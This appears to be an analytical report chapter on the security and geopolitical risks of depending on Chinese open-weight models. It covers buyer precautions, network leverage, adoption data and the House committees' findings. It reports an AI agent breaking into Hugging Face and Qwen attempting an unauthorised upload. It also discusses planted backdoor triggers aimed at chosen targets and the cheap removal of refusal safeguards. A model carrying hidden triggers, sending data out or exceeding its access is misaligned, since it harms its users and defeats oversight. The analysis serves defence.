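Most businesses will therefore be using models that nobody has cleared, and cloud providers offer little help. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only large provider to have publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. It also reports that Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", leaving customers to evaluate risk and safety.

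A company using an uncleared model can start by limiting what the model can access. A programming assistant rarely needs customer records, and it can often work without an open internet connection. Cohere's test environment had no such connection, which stopped Qwen's attempted upload. A person should approve actions that the company can't undo, such as deleting data or sending money. These precautions guard against accidents as well as sabotage, and they don't depend on knowing what would trigger a hidden behaviour.

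Users can also limit what the model learns about them. A developer asking for a login page rarely needs to mention that the customer is a defence contractor or a Uyghur charity. Omitting this detail removes one possible trigger, though an agent that reads the company's files will probably find it anyway.

Code from the model needs the same review as code from a stranger. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that automated scanners miss many real flaws, so the buyer should also attack the finished program, as Hirundo did. A second AI model can help with the review if it comes from a different family. If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, 9% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 30% when they miss the same ones. A reviewer built on the same base model as the model that wrote the code might overlook a flaw that the originator planted, and the product's name may not reveal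 the connection.

The buyer should also test the model with its own documents, tools and typical requests. A trigger aimed at the buyer is more likely to appear there than in a public benchmark, and the model is less likely to detect a test. If 3,000 replayed requests produce no misbehaviour, the buyer can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. That estimate covers only misbehaviour the tester would notice. For subtler flaws, the buyer can send the same request under its own name and under an invented one, and compare several hundred results.

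These tests apply to one exact set of weights, so the buyer should record the model's checksum and repeat the tests after every update or conversion. Companies that use identical files could share the work. Most will test slightly differently, which raises the chance that at least one company's requests include the trigger.

Restricting permissions doesn't prevent slanted advice, because the model needs no special access to give it. A shipping firm that uses a model to compare ports could ask a second model from another country the same question and have an employee check any cases where their answers differ.

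## How much leverage a dominant model family gives a state

Precautions like these can protect one company, but a state might gain power over thousands of companies without planting anything, because they had come to depend on its developers. Political scientists have studied this kind of power in banking and telecommunications, and their work helps us compare a popular model family with other things that countries rely on.

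### Hubs in global networks

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that states with control over the hubs can use them against others. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers usually connect to whoever already has the most connections, many services become more useful as more people join, and large providers often have lower costs. Once most users share a hub, even a better rival struggles to attract them, because nobody wants to move alone.

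A state can use a hub in two ways. It can observe others whose traffic passes through the hub (the panopticon effect), or it can cut them off from the network (the chokepoint effect). To do either, the state needs legal or physical control over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator cooperate.

SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, is the best-known example. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. When an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to its records in 1992, SWIFT refused. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed records. SWIFT complied, partly because it kept a duplicate set in Virginia, and the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorists'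 money.

In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, banned SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran's central bank and other large banks lost access to the international payment system, and restoring that access became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted alone, because it had no agency comparable to the US Treasury's sanctions office. On the internet, the United States collected enormous amounts of data from American technology companies but had few legal means of making them cut other countries off.

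This account challenges an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that globalisation produces many hubs and that imbalances between states shrink over time. Nye also argued that states with entangled economies have less reason to attack each other. Norrlof (2025) criticises the account as unoriginal, tracing similar ideas to several earlier writers. One of them, Susan Strange, held that a state able to shape the world's finance or technology can set the terms for everyone else and has less need to threaten anyone.

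Farrell and Newman acknowledge limits to their argument. Oil has too many sellers for any one to control the market this way. Overusing such control also drives users away. When the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman later edited a book of case studies with Daniel Drezner and wrote *Underground Empire* (2023), which, according to The Japan Times (2025), made the argument accessible to a wider public. In a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, they described how China had learned to use similar methods, notably through its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

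### What a state controls after a release

Rare earths make a good chokepoint because factories use them up and need more every month. A downloaded model isn't used up, and its weights work just as well after the developer closes or its government bans exports. The weights also don't transmit data to the developer on their own. The table shows how this changes when users depend on the developer in other ways.

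| What the customer relies on | What the home state could observe | What it could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the customer has already downloaded | Nothing, unless the model acts over a network | Nothing |
| The developer's own online service | Prompts, files and patterns of use | Everything, immediately |
| Future versions | Very little | Improvements |
| Licences and technical support | Who the large customers are | The legal right to use later releases, and help with faults |

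The hosted service gives a state by far the most leverage, and it resembles SWIFT closely. But a customer worried about this can usually rent the same open-weight model from an American or European company. That option doesn't exist for a closed model, so a country that relies on another country's closed models is more exposed in this respect than one that relies on its open models.

Withholding future versions would hurt more slowly. The customer would keep its current model but fall behind competitors until another developer released a better one. The loss depends on how far the next Chinese model surpasses the best alternative, and for how long. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees found the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Losing access to new Chinese models would therefore be inconvenient for companies that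 need open weights, but far less serious than losing access to the world's banks.

China only partly meets Farrell and Newman's two conditions. It has authority over Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and its agencies already review their models. But most of the world downloads those models from Hugging Face, an American company. The US government could try to make Hugging Face remove them or reveal which IP addresses had requested them, though users could turn to other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

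Strange's idea may fit models better than the chokepoint does. If most developers of small models start from Qwen, Alibaba's decisions about which languages to cover, which tools to support and which subjects to avoid become the default for people who have never dealt with the company, without anyone being threatened. A tilt in the model's values would also serve this kind of influence, though a slight tilt probably changes few minds among people who already have an opinion.

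### What the adoption figures measure

Chinese models lead on most public measures of open-weight use, but the measures count different things. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models that researchers named in scientific papers. The House committees' figure comes from their November 2026 report.

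| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year (House committees) | 41% | What people did with the files |
| Downloads of tracked language models since November 2023 (Lambert and Brand) | 56% | Copies that a company reuses internally |
| New derivatives published in February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% | Derivatives that companies keep private |
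| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that rents out many models, in January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 72.7% | Models that companies run themselves |
| Open-weight use in papers that relied on one model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | 60.5% | Everything outside research |

The 56% is 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads, and Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion. The committees' share is lower, possibly because Lambert and Brand left out many small specialised models. Qwen also accounts for nearly all of the new Chinese derivatives. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had already made more than 100,000 models from Qwen, but that total counts abandoned experiments and widely used products equally. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been converted to another format.

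None of these figures measures how much Chinese AI runs in hospitals, banks or power stations. A "download" in Lambert and Brand's data is any request for a model's files, including requests by automated tests. A test that fetches a small model every hour adds 8,760 downloads in a year, while a power company that downloads one model and runs it for five years adds one. About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and popular for experiments. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's deduplicated internal records because the public counts are less precise. Even an exact count of downloads would not show what the models are used for.

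Spending figures can also be a poor guide to how widely companies use the models, as IANS notes. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. To measure dependence in critical systems, a government would have to ask the operators which models they run, what those models can do without human approval, and how long it would take to replace them.

### The House committees' case

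The most detailed official argument that Chinese models create a dangerous dependence comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. They asked Anysphere and Airbnb for information in April 2026 and later added DoorDash. The Homeland Security Committee announced in July that the inquiry would continue (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026), and the committees published their findings on 20 November. In the headline of the accompanying press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the Select Committee accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

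The companies' own evidence shows large-scale use. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families for uses it considers more than trivial, though its threshold for that was only $5,000 in computing and running costs. According to Smalley, the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A failure in any of these would cost money and annoy people, but none is critical infrastructure. Coding is the most sensitive use, because Cursor's customers may install the code almost anywhere.

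The committees argue that China wants other countries to depend on its models. They cite an instruction from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence that some officials want foreigners to rely on Chinese models. That goal also gives them a reason not to plant hidden behaviours in the models, since the discovery of one backdoor could drive away the customers the policy is meant to attract.

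The committees' main historical comparison is with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress provided about $5 billion to remove and replace it, with $1.9 billion in December 2020 and the rest in December 2024, twelve years after the warning. The committees see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which had become common in American police departments and on farms before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

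The comparison with telecoms equipment is persuasive on how dependence grows, because companies choose Chinese models for much the same reasons. In their letter to Airbnb, the committees noted that the company had reportedly preferred Qwen to American models because it was cheaper and faster, according to MeriTalk. The comparison is weaker on what dependence allows. Telecoms equipment carries other people's calls and data, and usually needs software updates from its maker, which gives the maker continuing access. A model running on Airbnb's rented servers needs nothing more from Alibaba. However, a renamed derivative of Qwen is much harder to find than a Huawei antenna.

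Finding 5, which warns of differences that ordinary evaluations may miss, is the part of the report most relevant to hidden behaviour. Besides the research on weaker code, it cites an assessment that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) can build complete cyberattacks without help, according to Bot Mutiny. The committees add that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Testers found both the hacking ability, which was not hidden, and the weak safeguards. The research on weaker code fits the warning better, because a benchmark that never names a customer would miss such a gap in quality, but the gaps are small and may be accidental.

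### Commercial motives and mutual dependence

An ambitious company would do much of what the committees describe without government encouragement. A developer with little reputation abroad can win users by giving its models away, then earn money from hosting, support and larger versions. Meta also released its Llama models free of charge, though it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, presents the issue largely as competition, in which the United States bet on the most advanced models and may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

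Both explanations can be true, since a company can want customers while its government wants influence, and state investment can help with both. But a company that wants customers would be expected to raise prices once it has enough of them, while a state that wants influence would be expected to keep subsidising the models even when they lose money. The committees report heavy losses and state support at the leading Chinese developers, which fits the state-influence explanation. The losses alone are weak evidence, though, because many American AI companies also lose a great deal of money.

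Chinese and American AI companies depend on each other. Chinese laboratories allegedly distil American models, and the committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling them training data. If these claims are right, the United States could slow Chinese developers by cutting off the model access and data they continually need, whereas China can't switch off weights it has already published. American companies also sometimes rely on Chinese models in an emergency. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a Chinese open-weight model helped to contain it.

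Nye's argument about entanglement implies that both sides would show restraint here. The argument is weaker in a crisis, when a government may accept commercial losses that it would not accept in an ordinary year.

### What switching costs

A state can use a model family as a chokepoint only if users can't switch away from it quickly. In its evidence to the committees, DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately.

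DoorDash did not give a cost for this, but a rough estimate can assume that the difficult replacement would take five engineers six months, that each of the other 24 model families would take one engineer two weeks, and that an engineer costs $300,000 a year. The difficult case would then cost $750,000 and the rest about $280,000, for a total of about $1 million. Around 5,000 companies like DoorDash would have to make such a switch to reach the $5 billion that Congress spent on replacing telecoms equipment. The estimate leaves out any increase in running costs, which could exceed the engineering cost if the replacement model were much more expensive to use.

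Cursor would find it harder to switch. It would have to repeat most of its own extensive training to replace the Kimi base of Composer 2 immediately. But it retrains heavily for new versions anyway, so it could change the base at the next one with much less extra work. Cursor may have kept Kimi for Composer 2.5 because switching was difficult, or just because it still liked the model.

Figures for the whole market suggest that users leave fairly easily. In January 2025, Meta's models processed 37.4% of the text that Lambert and Brand recorded on OpenRouter. A year later they had dropped out of the ten most used open models altogether. Derivatives tell a similar story:

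- European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral, made up 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% in February 2026.
- Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.
- Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69% between January 2024 and February 2026.

This network has changed its main hub twice in about two years, so it is not much like SWIFT. Banks need SWIFT because other banks use it, but Airbnb gains little from DoorDash's choice of model. Shared tools, tutorials and ready-made derivatives give developers some reason to choose the most popular model, which may be enough to keep Qwen ahead for a while. The figures also come mainly from developers who are free to experiment. A hospital that had spent a year getting one model approved would switch far more slowly, but such hospitals barely appear in the data.

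### Bans, export limits and rival models

Governments on both sides have begun to change how much leverage the models provide. The US order excluding DeepSeek from federal civilian systems removes some of the most attractive targets for an intelligence service. But it names only one developer, so an agency could switch to another Chinese model and be no better protected. The two House committees would exclude all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

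Beijing could also reduce its own leverage by restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that China has considered this. The threat might help China in a trade negotiation, but carrying it out would give foreign companies a strong reason to switch, much as American restrictions pushed China towards making its own chips. Earlier models would stay in circulation with any planted behaviour intact, but the state would have fewer new customers to observe or influence.

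Licences are tightening as well. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and can't be revoked for users who follow its terms. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has Alibaba's own Qwen Community License, according to KIberblick. The committees say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could use these negotiations to raise prices, demand information about how a customer uses the model, or refuse customers its government dislikes. But enforcing a licence abroad means going to a foreign court, which would probably give a hostile state little help.

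A dominant model family gives a state less leverage when users have good substitutes. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, September 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post reports a similar appeal by two senior House Republicans for low-cost American models. Some American substitutes already exist. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. They found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short. Qwen's lead depends heavily on small models, so American developers may be closer to competing for large business systems than total downloads suggest.

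Substitute models from several countries would also make each planted behaviour less valuable, because it would reach fewer targets. Customers would not necessarily be safer from hidden behaviours, since an American or French developer could plant one too.

### The value of a secret that may work only once

A hidden behaviour would give a state a different kind of power from the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a way to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". The United States could tell Iran that it would lose access to SWIFT, carry out the threat, and later offer to restore access. A state can't bargain like this with a backdoor that nobody knows about. If it revealed the backdoor to make a threat, its targets would stop using the model, and if it gave no details, they might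 not believe the threat. A hidden behaviour is therefore more useful for spying, or for sabotage at the start of a war, than for changing another government's policy in peacetime.

The state also has to decide when to use it. In 2014 Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, then both at the University of Michigan, analysed this choice for secret weaknesses in computer systems. Let *V* be the value of having a working secret at the start of a year, and *w* how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. If the state waits, the secret still works next year with probability *P*. If the state uses it for an immediate gain *g*, the secret still works with a lower probability *S*. Waiting is worth *wPV* and using it is worth *g* + *wSV*, so the state should use it when

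*g* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

*S* is likely to be low for a planted behaviour in a public model, because every copy is identical and one victim who works out what happened can warn everyone. *P* depends on how long customers keep the model. If *P* is 0.9, *S* is 0.1 and *w* is close to 1, the state should wait for an opportunity worth at least 80% of *V*, such as a war. If customers replace their models so quickly that *P* is only 0.3, any opportunity worth more than 20% of *V* is worth taking, and *V* is also lower. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so a behaviour planted in only one version could lose most of its targets within a year or two. An originator could plant the behaviour again in every release, but it would then have to pass every new audit, and investigators could still search all the old copies.

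A state that plants a trigger in a public model also puts its own users at risk, because anyone who discovers the trigger could use it against them, as with the Juniper firewalls. According to IANS, the House committees found a July tender that required DeepSeek in a cyber training facility for China's army. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Large American companies use some of the same model families. The risk to China's own army is only weak evidence that the models are clean, because the developer could give the army a separate copy without the trigger.

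Proof of one backdoor could damage every Chinese developer, including those not involved, and undermine China's policy of building international influence through open models. A state would need to expect a very large gain from a single operation to take that risk.

### Targeted triggers, deniability and agents

A trigger could be specific to the work of a chosen target, which would spare the originator's own users and leave few incidents for anyone to investigate. Reaching that target would still be difficult. As an invented example, if there is a 30% chance that the target uses the model, a 30% chance that the behaviour survives the target's fine-tuning, a 50% chance that the trigger comes up, and a 30% chance that the result gets past review, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 1.4%. At those odds, a planted behaviour would be a poor way to attack one particular ministry.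 Across 1,000 possible targets, however, the same odds would give 13 or 14 successes, which could be enough for an intelligence service that did not need any particular one.

Deniability could also make exposure less damaging. The Qwen upload attempt that Cohere caught was probably an accident, but a planted behaviour might have looked much the same and caused its makers little more trouble. Crypto AG kept some of its customers for years after newspapers reported that its machines were rigged. But an originator can't count on customers staying, because they need much less evidence to change supplier than a court needs to convict. The US government excluded DeepSeek without having to prove that anyone had planted anything.

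The third feature is that companies increasingly use models as agents, which run programs, read files and send messages. An agent with network access could restore the panopticon effect that downloaded weights otherwise lack, because it could send out information by itself. Cohere wrote that on an ordinary developer's machine, Qwen's request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". An agent that can change files or settings could also do damage directly, even if no one installed flawed code.

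The leverage from a planted behaviour therefore depends more on what people let a model do than on how many download it. Airbnb's Qwen assistant answers 80,000 messages a day, but if it can only write replies, a hidden behaviour could do little beyond misleading guests. A single agent that maintains a bank's software could be worth more to a foreign intelligence service, even though it would add almost nothing to the download figures.
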